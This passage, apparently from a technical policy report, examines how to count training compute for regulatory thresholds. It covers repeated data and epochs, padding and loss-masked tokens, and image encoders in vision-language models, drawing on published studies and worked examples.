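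Developers also use "replay" to mean mixing text from an early stage of training into a later one. The final model learns from that text again, so these tokens count like any other repeats.

### How much a model learns from repeats

The evidence suggests that repeated tokens add little when data is repeated many times, but not in the first few epochs. It doesn't settle whether tokens that add little should count for less.

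The best-known early result comes from Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023. Yang and colleagues summarise it as showing that repeating data for up to four epochs was almost as good as using the same amount of fresh data, while returns diminished rapidly after about 40 epochs. Chai and Xiong cite two less encouraging studies, one from 2022 in which repeating a small part of the data damaged the model, and one from 2023 in which repetition harmed larger models more.

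To find out why these results differ, Chai and Xiong trained language models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text. The runs lasted 1 to 16 epochs and covered 5 to 300 processed tokens per parameter. For each model size, they also trained models for one epoch on different amounts of fresh text to get a curve showing how far the loss falls with more fresh data.

They could then look up how much fresh text would have produced the same loss as a run with repeats. If U_eq is that amount, the value of a repeated token is:

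value = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

Suppose a model trained for four passes over 1 billion unique tokens reaches the same loss as a model trained for one pass over 3.4 billion fresh tokens. The 3 billion repeated tokens are worth 2.4 billion fresh ones, so each repeated token has a value of 0.8. A value of 1 means repeats are as good as fresh text, and 0 means they add nothing.

In the second epoch, a repeated token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. More epochs lowered the value, especially in short runs. With eight epochs, repeats were useless or harmful at 5 processed tokens per parameter, but each was worth about 0.65 fresh tokens at 300. These figures are averages over all the repeats in a run, so repeats in the last epoch were worth less than the average.

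Chai and Xiong call the point where this average falls to one half the critical epoch count. Their measurements fit the formula:

critical epoch count ≈ 2.7 × (D/P)^0.24

The formula gives a threshold of about 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, and between 10 and 11 epochs at 300. Fifteen times as many tokens per parameter therefore only roughly doubles the threshold. For a given ratio, model size made little difference.

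Repeats can also make a model worse. In about a quarter of the comparisons Chai and Xiong could make, the model with repeats had a higher loss than one that had seen the same data once.

### Why larger models seem to tolerate fewer epochs

In another experiment, Chai and Xiong gave every model the same 1 billion unique tokens. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. This might suggest that repeating data will soon be useless for large models.

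But the larger model also had far less unique data for its size, about half a token per parameter compared with about eight. When Chai and Xiong instead increased the dataset in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs for web text stayed close to four, from 23 million parameters to 1.2 billion. The harm depends mainly on this ratio:

z = (R − 1) / (U/P)

Repetition raised the loss by about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte compared with an equally long run on fresh data, where z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. A lower loss means the model predicts unseen text better. With four epochs and 20 processed tokens per parameter, the increase is only about 0.01 bits per byte. This helps explain why Muennighoff and colleagues found four epochs nearly harmless, while other researchers found damage when they repeated a small dataset many times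 or gave a large model too little data.

Even when P, U and R are all the same, the result can differ:

- **Order.** Showing the model each portion of the data several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with going through the whole dataset and starting again.
- **Type of text.** After 16 epochs, a small model trained on computer code had a loss 0.16 above its best, while one trained on books had not got worse.
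- **Concentration.** Two runs with the same numbers of processed and unique tokens differed slightly, by 0.004, because one of them repeated a smaller subset more often.

Splitting the text differently in each epoch lowered the loss by 0.154 at 16 epochs but raised it by 0.021 in a single epoch.

All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Chai and Xiong trained them without dropout or weight decay. Weight decay discourages a model from memorising its data, and they cite evidence that it reduces the harm from repetition, so their formulas may overstate this harm for developers who use it. They measured how well the models predict text but did not test what the models can do.

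### Evidence from longer runs

Yang and colleagues tested repetition with a larger model and actual tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two passes over 200 billion tokens, and another of the same design on one pass over 400 billion unique tokens. The first model answered 53.57% of benchmark questions correctly on average, and the second 53.65%.

The models' scores differed more on individual tests than on average. The model that saw fresh data did better on a set of hard science questions (41.5% against 38.3%) but worse on a set of general knowledge questions (13.6% against 18.8%). Differences in both directions suggest a good deal of chance, so the nearly identical averages are partly luck. The models also predicted unseen text almost equally well, which is stronger evidence that the second epoch did little harm.

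Both runs took about 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Counting only unique tokens would make the first run appear to use half as much compute as the second, although the resulting models were about equally good.

Training for twenty epochs did lower scores. A model that saw 10 billion tokens twenty times averaged 47.7%, compared with 53.2% for one that saw 200 billion unique tokens, again with the same compute. At a trillion processed tokens, twenty passes over 50 billion tokens gave 55.4%, compared with 57.1% for about two passes over 482 billion. The gap was smaller, but Yang and colleagues think that several of the benchmarks had plateaued by then.

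A developer may want far more repeats if the aim is for a model to memorise its training text. Karmim and colleagues went over their data hundreds of times so that the models would memorise the invented biographies completely. The models then answered about 97% of questions about single facts correctly, but almost none that required combining two facts. Karmim and colleagues didn't test whether fewer passes would have been enough, but their experiment shows that loss on unseen text isn't the only way to judge a repeat.

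### Should a repeat count for less?

During the first few epochs, repeated tokens use as much compute as fresh ones and improve the model nearly as much, so it hardly matters whether a threshold is meant to measure effort or capability. The distinction matters with heavy repetition, because repeated tokens still use as much compute but add much less capability. Model G is an extreme case.

Model G processed about 3,850 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Chai and Xiong's formula gives a critical epoch count of about 20, though this is a rough extrapolation because they tested only up to 300 tokens per parameter. Model G trained for 164 epochs, far more than 20, so its repeated tokens were probably worth less than half as much as fresh tokens on average.

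If each repeated token counted as half a fresh one, Model G would have about 5 trillion tokens and 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP, below the criterion. To stay above it, each repeated token would have to count as at least 0.64 of a fresh one. Someone who wants a threshold to track capability could therefore reasonably say that 6PD gives too high a figure for Model G.

A discount would be hard to apply, though. Chai and Xiong needed a series of comparison runs for each model size to measure the value of repeats, and for a very large model those runs could take more compute than the training itself. A regulator could use a standard formula instead, but the value of repeats also depends on the order and type of the text and on the training method, so developers would have grounds to dispute the result. When repeats make the model worse, a discount based on their value could make reported compute fall as training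 continued.

Fresh tokens also differ in value. Training on a page of spam may improve a model less than a second pass over a page of a good textbook, yet nobody proposes counting the spam as fewer tokens. It would be odd to adjust for value only when a text is repeated.

The EU rules have another way to handle a model like Model G. The Commission treats the 10^23 criterion as indicative, and in exceptional cases a model that exceeds it but lacks general capabilities is not a general-purpose model. A regulator can therefore consider what the model can do without changing how to count its compute.

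Counting only unique tokens would also be easy to exploit. A developer near a threshold could train for two epochs on half as much data, get a model of about the same quality and report half the compute. With four epochs on a quarter of the data, it could report a quarter of the compute, probably still with little loss of quality. A run that used almost 4 × 10^25 FLOP could then stay below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25.

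## Whether padding and other positions without a learning signal count

Padding is filler added to make sequences equally long, and most language models learn nothing from it. It can take up more than half of the positions a model processes, so counting it can more than double a compute figure.

### How padding gets into a batch

Suppose a batch holds four documents of 900, 400, 300 and 100 tokens. The simplest way to make the rows equally long is to pad each document to the length of the longest. The batch then has 4 × 900 = 3,600 positions, of which 1,700 hold real tokens and 1,900, or 53%, hold padding.

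Two masks keep padding from affecting the model. In attention, the model scores each pair of tokens in a sequence and turns the scores into weights, which determine how much one token draws on another. An attention mask replaces the scores for padding with a very large negative number, which makes their weights zero. A loss mask leaves predictions at padding positions out of the loss.

The masks don't reduce the arithmetic. Most of a model's parameters are in layers that handle each position separately, and a padding position goes through them like any other, using 2P operations in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the derivatives at padding positions are all zero because changing a value there would not change the loss. But these zeros are rows in the same matrices as the derivatives for real tokens, so the chip multiplies them too, using another 4P operations. Each masked padding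 position therefore takes the full six operations per parameter but contributes nothing to the parameter updates.

### What packing removes and what it adds

Developers can avoid most padding by packing several documents into one sequence. If sequences have 1,024 positions, the 900-token document can share one with the 100-token document, and the other two documents can share another. The batch then has 2,048 positions, of which 348 (17%) are still padding.

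Packing usually adds a separator token after each document. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes separators in its packing recipe. A left-to-right language model normally learns where a text ends by learning to predict the separator, so there is no good reason to treat the separator as padding. In the example, four separators would replace four filler positions and make up about 0.2% of the batch.

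Many developers also add a mask between documents, so that a token can attend only to tokens in its own document, and restart the position numbers at each document. If the software calculates all the attention scores in the two packed sequences and then masks the forbidden ones, it calculates about 2.1 million scores in each attention operation. If it calculates only the scores within documents, it calculates about 1.1 million. The 6PD formula leaves out attention scores either way.

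Some researchers don't mask attention between documents, but this choice doesn't affect the number of processed tokens. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026), a paper on small Romanian language models, describes joining all the training stories into one stream and cutting it into blocks of 2,048 tokens. The paper lists as an advantage that the model sees the transitions between stories. In *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026), the researchers blocked attention between examples because they were continuing to train a model that already followed instructions.

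When documents don't fit training sequences exactly, a developer can add padding or drop some text. *Improving Continual Pre-training Through Seamless Data Packing* (2025) compares a method that drops tokens with one that adds padding. On PubMed, a collection of medical texts, the first dropped 51,000 tokens and the second added 75,000 padding positions. On BBC News articles, the figures were 7,000 and 140,000. Dropped tokens are in the dataset but never pass through the model, so multiplying the dataset's size by the number of epochs slightly overstates the number of tokens processed.

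### Padding that never reaches the chip

Some software removes padding before the calculation starts. It joins the documents end to end and records where each one begins, so the attention code can process each document at its own length. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) fine-tuned Italian medical models this way. *NSP* (2026), a paper on training with long sequences, similarly defines a batch by a token budget instead of a number of equal-length rows.

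For a model with 1 billion parameters, the same four documents can therefore give three different compute figures:

| Arrangement | Positions | Filler | Compute by 6PD, filler included (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded to 900 | 3,600 | 53% | 2.2 × 10^13 |
| Packed into two sequences of 1,024 | 2,048 | 17% | 1.2 × 10^13 |
| Joined without filler | 1,700 | None | 1.0 × 10^13 |

Two developers can both report 1,700 tokens even if one's software removes the padding and the other's chips process 3,600 positions, padding included. Both would write 6PD with the same D, so a reader couldn't tell the two runs apart. The result would reflect the operations the chips performed in the first run, but in the second it would reflect only the operations that an efficient run would have needed.

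### A measured total with and without padding

*Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (Ziegler, Krebs and Elliott, 2026) reports compute totals both ways. It compares models that read text as tokens, as bytes (the numbers computers use to store characters) or as pixels in an image of the text. The models were small, with 5.6 to 13.8 million parameters, and were trained on translations of the same sentences. Some read only English or Chinese, while others read a group of five languages.

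Ziegler and colleagues padded every sentence to the length of the longest one in its language or group. They used a tool to count the operations in one forward and backward pass through each model, then multiplied that count by the number of sentences and epochs. The attention mask hid the padding, but the chip still did the calculations for it, so the total included those operations.

They then worked out what the same training would have taken without padding. Every operation they counted is a matrix multiplication whose size depends on the length of the sentence. The compute for one sentence of n positions is therefore:

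compute = a + b × n + c × n²

The squared term comes from attention, which scores each position against every other. Measuring the compute at three lengths gave a, b and c, and the formula then exactly predicted the compute at a fourth length. Summing the formula over the true lengths of all the sentences gave the total compute without padding.

Padding accounted for 58% to 79% of the arithmetic, so the totals were lower by a factor of 2.4 to 4.7 without it.

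Removing the padding didn't change the ranking of the three encodings, but it did change the gaps in compute between them. For five languages in five scripts, bytes took 4.86 times as much compute per sentence as tokens with padding and 3.55 times as much without it. One Hindi sentence of 983 bytes had set the padded length for the whole group, although the average was 210 bytes. For five languages written in Cyrillic, removing the padding raised the ratio from 3.78 to 4.66, because a single Serbian sentence of 187 tokens had inflated the compute for the token version, where the average was 53 tokens.

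This is an unusually large amount of padding, because Ziegler and colleagues padded to the longest sentence in the whole group rather than in each batch. But the result suggests that padding is less of a problem when researchers compare models that all have it. A legal threshold applies to one model's total, so the effect of padding doesn't cancel out.

### How much padding training runs contain

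Padding was once common in large-scale training. *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (Krell, Perez and colleagues, 2021) examined the Wikipedia data used to train BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. With sequences of 512 positions, 4.17 billion of the 8.33 billion positions were padding. The padding arose because BERT's data preparation joined whole sentences, which rarely filled a sequence exactly, and deliberately cut 10% of the sequences short. With sequences of 128 positions, which left less room to fill, only about a sixth of positions were padding. The paper's worst case was a set of short sentences for fine-tuning, which was 89% padding.

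How much padding packing removes depends on how the developer combines the sequences. Krell and colleagues found that about 78% of positions held real tokens when they joined BERT's sequences in the order they came, compared with 99.7% when they chose combinations of up to three sequences that fitted together. They estimated that the second method would make training 1.9 times as fast, after allowing for a loss of about 4% from the extra masking.

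They also trained a large version of BERT on the packed data and found that it learned as well as one trained with padding. This is good evidence that a model learns nothing from masked padding. A packed batch holds about twice as many real sequences, so for a fair comparison the developer has to make the batches smaller or adjust other settings.

According to Krell and colleagues, the papers on several influential early language models, including GPT-3, didn't report how much padding remained after packing. Estimates for these models that multiply batch size by the number of steps may therefore include an unknown amount of padding.

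Padding is now usually negligible in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. For example, the Romanian corpus in *TF3-RO-50M* is packed into one continuous stream of about a billion tokens, so only the last block can be incomplete, leaving at most 2,047 positions to fill or drop. *TF3-RO-50M* describes this packing as the prevailing practice for large language models, and *NSP* calls packing the standard choice for training on long sequences.

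Fine-tuning can involve far more padding, because a dataset may mix one-line instructions with long documents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says padding wastes 50–80% of compute when sequence lengths vary a lot and the developer pads to the longest one. With packing, it says, 85–95% of positions should hold real tokens. These figures look like rules of thumb rather than measurements of particular runs, but they are consistent with Krell and colleagues' findings.

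Developers can also reduce padding by putting sequences of similar length in the same batch. If the 900-token document shares a batch with the 400-token one, and the 300-token document with the 100-token one, the four fill 2,400 positions, and padding falls from 53% to 29%. Sorting and packing also shorten the time some chips spend waiting for others to finish longer sequences, as *Preference Packing* (2026) and *Hierarchical Balance Packing* (2025) explain. Waiting wastes time and money but adds nothing to the compute total, because a waiting chip performs no training operations.

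Measured figures for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers, are hard to find. The answers can vary greatly in length, so a developer who doesn't pack them could end up with a lot of padding.

Even heavy padding in fine-tuning may barely change a model's total token count. SmolLM3, the open model from the previous section, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training and 37.5 billion unique tokens during it. If the developer went over those post-training tokens once and 80% of the positions were padding, the padding would take up 150 billion positions, or about 1.3% of the whole run. This reasoning doesn't apply when a developer uses a large share of its compute for reinforcement learning.

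The European Commission's guidelines set a separate compute threshold for deciding when a company that only fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations. Nearly all the compute such a company counts may come from fine-tuning, so padding could decide whether it crosses the threshold.

### Prompts that the model reads but doesn't predict

Loss-masked tokens, such as prompts in fine-tuning, may seem to belong with padding, since neither has a prediction that counts toward the loss.

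But the answer's tokens attend to the prompt, so the loss on the answer depends on the values that the model calculates at the prompt's positions. In the backward pass, generally nonzero derivatives flow through attention to those positions, so the parameter updates depend partly on how the model processed the prompt. A little work is wasted in the final layer, because its output at most prompt positions is not used. Otherwise, a prompt token uses the same six operations per parameter as an answer token, and those operations help train the model.

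Leaving out loss-masked tokens could lower a reported compute figure a great deal, and would be a much worse omission than leaving out padding. If a developer trains a model to write a 50-token summary of a 1,000-token contract, the model processes 1,050 tokens, but only the 50 in the summary count toward the loss. Counting only those 50 would understate the compute by a factor of 21.

Some developers don't mask prompts. The packing recipe in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, for example, leaves only padding out of the loss. If loss-masked tokens didn't count, two developers who fine-tuned the same model on the same data could report very different totals because only one of them masked prompts.

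### Models that learn to produce padding

Padding has a learning signal in some diffusion language models. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a row of placeholders and replaces them with text over several steps. In training, the software replaces a random selection of the answer's tokens with placeholders, and the model learns to predict the original tokens.

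*LaViDa* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2025) presents a diffusion language model that answers questions about images. The user must set the length of the answer before the model starts writing. If the user sets 100 positions and the answer needs only 12 tokens, the model has to fill the other 88 with padding. To teach it to do this, Li and colleagues added padding to the training answers and included it in the loss. They took this approach from LLaDA, an earlier diffusion language model.

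This padding should count because the model learns from it to leave unused space at the end of a short answer. A left-to-right model learns something similar from a single end-of-text token. A rule for excluding padding must therefore apply only to padding that the software masks from both the loss and attention.

Diffusion training also shows why the number of tokens with a loss is a poor measure of compute. On average, about half of the answer's tokens are hidden at a time, and the loss covers only those. The model uses the visible tokens to predict the hidden ones. To make better use of the data, Li and colleagues gave the model two copies of each answer and hid the tokens in one copy that were visible in the other. The model therefore processed each answer token twice but had a loss on it only once.

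### Two readings of the EU annex

The two readings of the European Commission's annex give different totals only when the chip processes padding. That padding is part of each pass over the batch but contributes nothing to the parameter updates. If the software removes the padding beforehand, both readings give the same total.

Another phrase in the annex seems to support including padding. The Commission describes the architecture-based approach as estimating "the number of operations performed", and a chip performs operations on masked padding. But the phrase can't mean that every operation counts, because the Commission allows developers to leave out the operations a chip performs when it recalculates activations.

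The Commission's general rule for the systemic-risk threshold is that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Masked padding doesn't contribute, so this rule supports leaving it out.

Discarded synthetic text is a weak precedent for counting padding. The Commission counts that text because the developer could not have done without it. Padding is necessary to run a batch only if the data is arranged in a certain way, and a developer can usually train on the same documents with hardly any padding, as Krell and colleagues did with BERT.

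By contrast, prompts in fine-tuning and the padding in LaViDa count on either reading, because they are part of each pass and also affect how the parameters change.

### Is padding like recomputation?

The Frontier Model Forum excludes recomputation, and the case for excluding padding is arguably stronger, because recomputation can at least let a developer train a model that would otherwise not fit in memory.

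In practice, padding is harder to deal with than recomputation because there is no limit to how much it can raise the total. Recomputing every activation adds only a third. In the example with four documents, padding more than doubles the total, and if it filled 80% of all positions, it would multiply the total by five.

The 6PD formula always leaves out recomputation, but it can include padding if D is calculated from the batch size and the number of steps instead of from unique tokens and epochs. Two people at the same developer could therefore report different totals without either deciding whether padding should count.

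Recomputation is also easier to check, since it is a setting in the training code. The amount of padding depends on the lengths of the documents in each batch, so an auditor would need the training logs or the data to check it. Developers could make that check much easier by recording two totals during training, one for real tokens and one for all positions. This would take almost no extra work, because the software already has to identify padding to mask it.

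Casper and colleagues worry that exemptions like these let developers leave out substantial parts of their work. An exemption for masked padding seems less open to this than one for repeated or loss-masked tokens, because a developer can't hide useful training in padding. Adding padding on purpose would only waste chip time, since subtracting it would restore the original figure. But a developer could still overstate the amount of padding and subtract real tokens along with it.

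Whether to count padding hardly matters for a well-packed pretraining run. Padding would normally be far below 5% of the total, and the Forum allows approximations to change a figure by up to 5%. In fine-tuning, padding may exceed that limit even with packing, if *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is right that 5–15% of positions typically remain empty.

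## How image inputs are turned into tokens and counted

Text tokens go through only the language model, but an image usually goes through two networks, and the number of tokens often changes between the first and the second. Anyone who estimates compute as 6PD therefore has to decide which network's parameters to use for P and which token count to use for D.

### From pixels to backbone tokens

Gemma 3, a family of open models that Google released in 2025, is a good example. As *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it, the model reads an image in four steps:

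1. The software cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into square patches 14 pixels wide. That makes 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096.
2. An encoder with about 417 million parameters processes the patches. It is itself a transformer, so each patch goes through all its layers, much as a text token goes through a language model.
3. The software averages the encoder's outputs in blocks of four by four, which leaves 16 rows of 16, or 256.
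4. A projection, which is a single matrix, converts these 256 outputs to the width of the backbone. The backbone then processes them together with the text tokens.

Some models skip the third step. A 224 × 224-pixel image cut into 14-pixel patches gives only 256 patches, so the backbone can take them all. Gemma 3 also uses 256 tokens per image, although its encoder processes sixteen times as many patches.

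The number of images in a dataset is a poor guide to the number of tokens, because doubling an image's height and width quadruples its patches. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists limits of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens per image for Gemma 4's encoders, so the same image can take up sixteen times as many tokens at the highest limit as at the lowest. Training compute depends on the limit used in training. Gemma 3 can split a large image into crops and encode each one, but the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says it does this only when answering users, so cropping adds nothing to training compute.

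Published token counts don't always refer to the same step. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives 4,096 tokens per image for Gemma 3's encoder and 256 for that of InternVL3-14B, another open model. The Gemma 3 figure is the count before merging. The InternVL3-14B figure is probably the count after merging, since the model reads images of 448 × 448 pixels, which have 1,024 patches if they are 14 pixels wide.

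### Saving work and leaving it out

Merging reduces the backbone's computation. Suppose a developer trains both a 27-billion-parameter backbone and a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder. Without merging, the backbone would need 6 × 27 billion × 4,096 operations for one image, or 6.6 × 10^14 FLOP. With sixteenfold merging, it needs 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP. Counting 256 backbone tokens for this image does not understate the backbone's computation, because the backbone processes only 256 tokens after merging.

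The total is too low only if the developer leaves out operations that the chips performed. This can happen in two ways: by leaving out the encoder, or by leaving out the images altogether and counting only the text. If the image in the example comes with a caption of 64 tokens, the possible totals are:

| What the developer counts | Compute for one image and caption (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Caption only | 1.0 × 10^13 |
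| Caption and backbone image tokens | 5.2 × 10^13 |
| Caption, backbone image tokens and encoder | 6.2 × 10^13 |
| Caption and all 4,096 patches, as if each went through the backbone | 6.7 × 10^14 |

The third row is correct. The last row is about eleven times too high, so counting patches instead of backbone tokens is no more reliable unless one also uses the encoder's parameter count instead of the backbone's.

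It is easy to count only the caption tokens and mistakenly leave out the image tokens. Developers often report dataset size in text tokens, and many models that read images have no loss on the image tokens, so a count of the tokens they learn to predict excludes the images. The model still processes the image tokens and uses them to predict the text, as it does with loss-masked prompts.

Another shortcut is to add the encoder's parameters to the backbone's and multiply the sum by the number of backbone tokens. This makes two errors in opposite directions. In the example, it counts only a sixteenth of the encoder's work on images, because the encoder processed 4,096 patches, not 256. But it also includes encoder compute for every text token, although text never enters the encoder. The errors generally don't cancel, though they do with fourfold merging when images make up a quarter of the backbone's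 tokens.

### How much the encoder adds

The size of the first omission is easy to work out. Let E be the number of parameters in the encoder, P the number in the backbone, and m the merging factor, meaning the number of patches per backbone token. An image with n patches takes 6 × E × n operations in the encoder and 6 × P × n/m in the backbone. Dividing the first by the second gives the encoder's compute as a share of the backbone's compute on images:

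omitted share = (E / P) × m

The encoder's share of compute is the same for large and small images because the number of patches cancels out. A higher merging factor raises this share because the backbone processes fewer tokens while the encoder's compute stays the same.

To get the effect on a whole training run, multiply this share by the proportion of the backbone's tokens that come from images. That proportion was about 24% in the experiments that Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, ran at Meta and New York University. With an encoder of 0.4 billion parameters and sixteenfold merging, the results are:

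| Backbone parameters | Omitted share of backbone image compute | Addition to the backbone's total compute if 24% of its tokens are image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 160% | 38% |
| 27 billion | 24% | 5.7% |
| 400 billion | 1.6% | 0.4% |

The encoder uses more compute per image than the smallest backbone does. With the largest backbone, leaving out the encoder barely changes the estimate, but leaving out the images would still remove 24% of the backbone's compute. So for models near the systemic-risk threshold, it is much more important to check that D includes the image tokens than that the estimate includes the encoder.

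This conclusion depends on encoders staying small while backbones grow, and some evidence suggests that they do. Gemma 3 uses the same encoder in its 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) calls an encoder of roughly 400 million parameters a representative practical choice, and notes that its share of the model shrinks as the backbone grows. Brown and colleagues found that, on a backbone of 6.4 billion parameters, an encoder with 1.7 billion did about as well as one with 0.4 billion, so developers seem to have little reason to make the encoder much bigger.

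For a mixture-of-experts model, P in the formula should be the number of active parameters, so the encoder's share can be large. Gemma 4 has a dense version with 31 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts version with 26 billion, of which 3.8 billion are active. Each has an encoder with 550 million parameters. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* describes another Gemma 4 model that merges patches in three-by-three blocks. If these two versions do the same, the omitted share would be 16% for the dense version and 130% for the mixture-of-experts version had the encoder been trained. Google froze the encoder, so both figures are lower in practice.

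Like 6PD, the formula leaves out attention, which can matter for encoders. The 400-million-parameter encoder in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* has a width of 1,152. By the rule of thumb in *How To Scale Your Model*, comparing 4,096 patches with one another would add roughly 45% to the compute of an encoder that wide, while comparing 256 patches would add about 3%. The shares in the table are therefore somewhat too low for high-resolution images.

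### Frozen encoders

A frozen encoder takes a third as much compute as one in training, because it needs only the forward pass. The backward pass runs from the loss towards the input and can stop at the earliest parameters being trained, which come after the frozen encoder. Each patch then takes two operations per encoder parameter instead of six. With sixteenfold merging and a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder, the omitted share falls to 53% for a 4-billion-parameter backbone, 8% for one with 27 billion and 0.5% for one with 400 billion.

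Erben and colleagues instead count four operations per frozen parameter. That figure is correct for frozen parameters that lie between the loss and something the developer is still training. For example, if a developer freezes the backbone and trains only the encoder, the derivatives must pass back through the whole backbone to reach the encoder, so training skips only the calculation for adjusting the backbone's own parameters. The four-operation rule would give twice the actual compute for a frozen encoder.

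Google froze the encoders in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, but *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a report on a Korean model, describes an encoder that its developers kept training throughout so that the model would learn to handle Korean images. A compute estimate for a model with an encoder therefore depends on whether and for how long the developer froze the encoder.

It is less clear whether a frozen encoder's forward passes should count at all. A developer can run the encoder over the dataset once and reuse the stored outputs in every epoch. That looks like preparing data, which Erben and colleagues exclude from training compute. Under their test, an operation counts if it updates the final model's parameters or produces something that depends on the model's current state, and a frozen encoder's forward pass does neither.

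But the encoder, unlike a program that resizes pictures, is part of the finished model. Its outputs also matter a good deal. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, trained a small language model to read images with and without a frozen encoder. They measured how well it predicted the digits in answers about documents when given either the real document or a uniform grey picture in its place. Using the real picture raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only two or three percentage points without it.

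The frozen encoder seems to fall under the European Commission's general rule for the systemic-risk threshold, since it contributes to the model's capabilities. Storing the outputs doesn't change that, but it means the encoder's compute should count once per image, not once per epoch.

Ge and colleagues' experiment also shows that training runs with equal token counts can use different amounts of compute. They trained both versions of the model on the same 40 billion tokens. Half of each batch was text alone, and in the other half each image came with 254 image tokens and 86 text tokens on average, so image tokens made up about 37% of the total. The encoder had about 0.4 billion parameters and merged every four patches into one token, while the backbone had only 323 million parameters, excluding embeddings. By the formula, the frozen encoder added about 60% to the compute of the run. The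 comparison was meant to hold the data equal, so this doesn't undermine it, but an estimate based on tokens and backbone parameters would give both runs the same compute.

### Lifetime compute and token-equivalents

To compare ways of processing images at equal compute, Brown and colleagues count what they call lifetime compute, the total training compute of every stage that produces the final model. This includes any earlier training of the encoder or the language model on its own. They leave out recomputation of activations, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, and count only the forward pass of a frozen encoder.

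They also leave out a final round of instruction tuning, which they treat as part of the test because every model gets the same one. Leaving it out makes sense for comparing models but not for a legal total. In that round the images are 448 × 448 pixels, so each takes 1,024 tokens instead of 256.

To make their totals easier to grasp, Brown and colleagues convert them into token-equivalents. A run's token-equivalents are the number of tokens that a text-only model with the same backbone could have processed with the same compute:

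token-equivalents = lifetime compute / training compute per text token

Training the 1.7-billion-parameter backbone on one text token takes 1.17 × 10^10 FLOP, so a budget of 2.34 × 10^21 FLOP equals 200 billion token-equivalents.

That budget allows 47,700 parameter updates for the text-only model, but only 45,300 for a model with an encoder that trains alongside the backbone, because the encoder uses part of the compute. Each update uses 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens in both cases, so the model with the encoder processes about 190 billion backbone tokens instead of 200 billion.

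These figures can be used to check the omitted-share formula. The encoder has 0.4 billion parameters and does no merging, so it uses 6 × 0.4 billion operations per image token. Since 24% of all tokens are image tokens, the encoder should add about 4.9% to the text model's compute per token. The numbers of updates imply 5.3%, and attention inside the encoder may explain part of the difference.

The 24% comes from the mixture of data. About 30% of the training sequences contain images and captions, and image tokens fill about 80% of those. The model has no loss on any of them. One training run can therefore have three token counts:

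- 200 billion token-equivalents, which correspond to the full compute
- 190 billion backbone tokens, which leave out the encoder and give a figure 5% too low
- about 144 billion text tokens, which also leave out the images in the backbone and give a figure 28% too low

Token-equivalents are convenient for comparing different kinds of model, but they can't replace a method for counting compute, because calculating them requires knowing the compute first. They could also cause confusion if a developer reported them in a field meant for data, since the model in this example never processed 200 billion tokens.

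### What it costs to pretrain an encoder

Most developers start with an encoder that someone has already trained, often to match pictures with their captions. Brown and colleagues point out that this earlier training can take more compute than the later training on images and text together.

SigLIP 2, a widely used family of encoders from Google, is their main example. Its developers trained it on 40 billion image–text examples, which Brown and colleagues convert to 10 trillion image tokens, or about 256 per image. For an encoder with 0.4 billion parameters, that comes to:

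6 × 0.4 billion × 10 trillion = 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

This is almost twice the largest budget in Brown and colleagues' main comparisons with a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone.

The true figure is probably higher, because processing the image tokens is only part of the training compute. The original SigLIP trained each image network together with a caption network of the same size. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) gives 64 text tokens per example. If SigLIP 2 followed the same pattern, the caption network would add another 0.6 × 10^22 FLOP. *SigLIP 2* (2025) also describes a decoder that learns to write captions, and two further training tasks in the last 20% of the run. Developers who later use the encoder discard the caption network, but the encoder needed it to learn. Brown and colleagues accordingly count the full compute of earlier training for each of their own pretrained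 encoders.

Training at higher resolution can also add many image tokens. The original SigLIP was trained on 5 billion more examples at each target resolution. At 448 × 448 pixels with 14-pixel patches, that would add 5 trillion image tokens, half as many as in the main run, from an eighth as many examples.

The 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP for image tokens is about a quarter of the EU's 10^23 criterion for a general-purpose model but only 0.24% of the systemic-risk threshold. Model A, one of the language models in the European Commission's examples, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. If its developer had added a SigLIP 2 encoder, the image tokens alone would have brought the total to 9.9 × 10^22, just short of the criterion. Counting the caption network too would have brought it to 1.05 × 10^23, above the criterion, before any further training to connect the encoder with the language model.

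The Commission's guidelines are clearest for the systemic-risk threshold, where whether to count the encoder's pretraining matters least. For that threshold, the developer must include the compute behind any existing weights it builds into its model. For the 10^23 criterion, the guidelines refer only to compute that directly contributes to parameter updates "in the model". The encoder's pretraining did update parameters that are now in the model, but another company may have carried it out years earlier, when the encoder was a separate model. Including it seems slightly more natural, since nobody would leave out the first stage of a language model's training because the developer later added a second.

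Erben and colleagues are inconsistent about how to count the compute of components that were trained separately and then combined. In their measurement guidance, they sum the compute of all the components. Elsewhere, for models built from existing parameters, they suggest counting only the largest component's compute. By that rule, an encoder attached to a larger language model would usually add nothing to the total.

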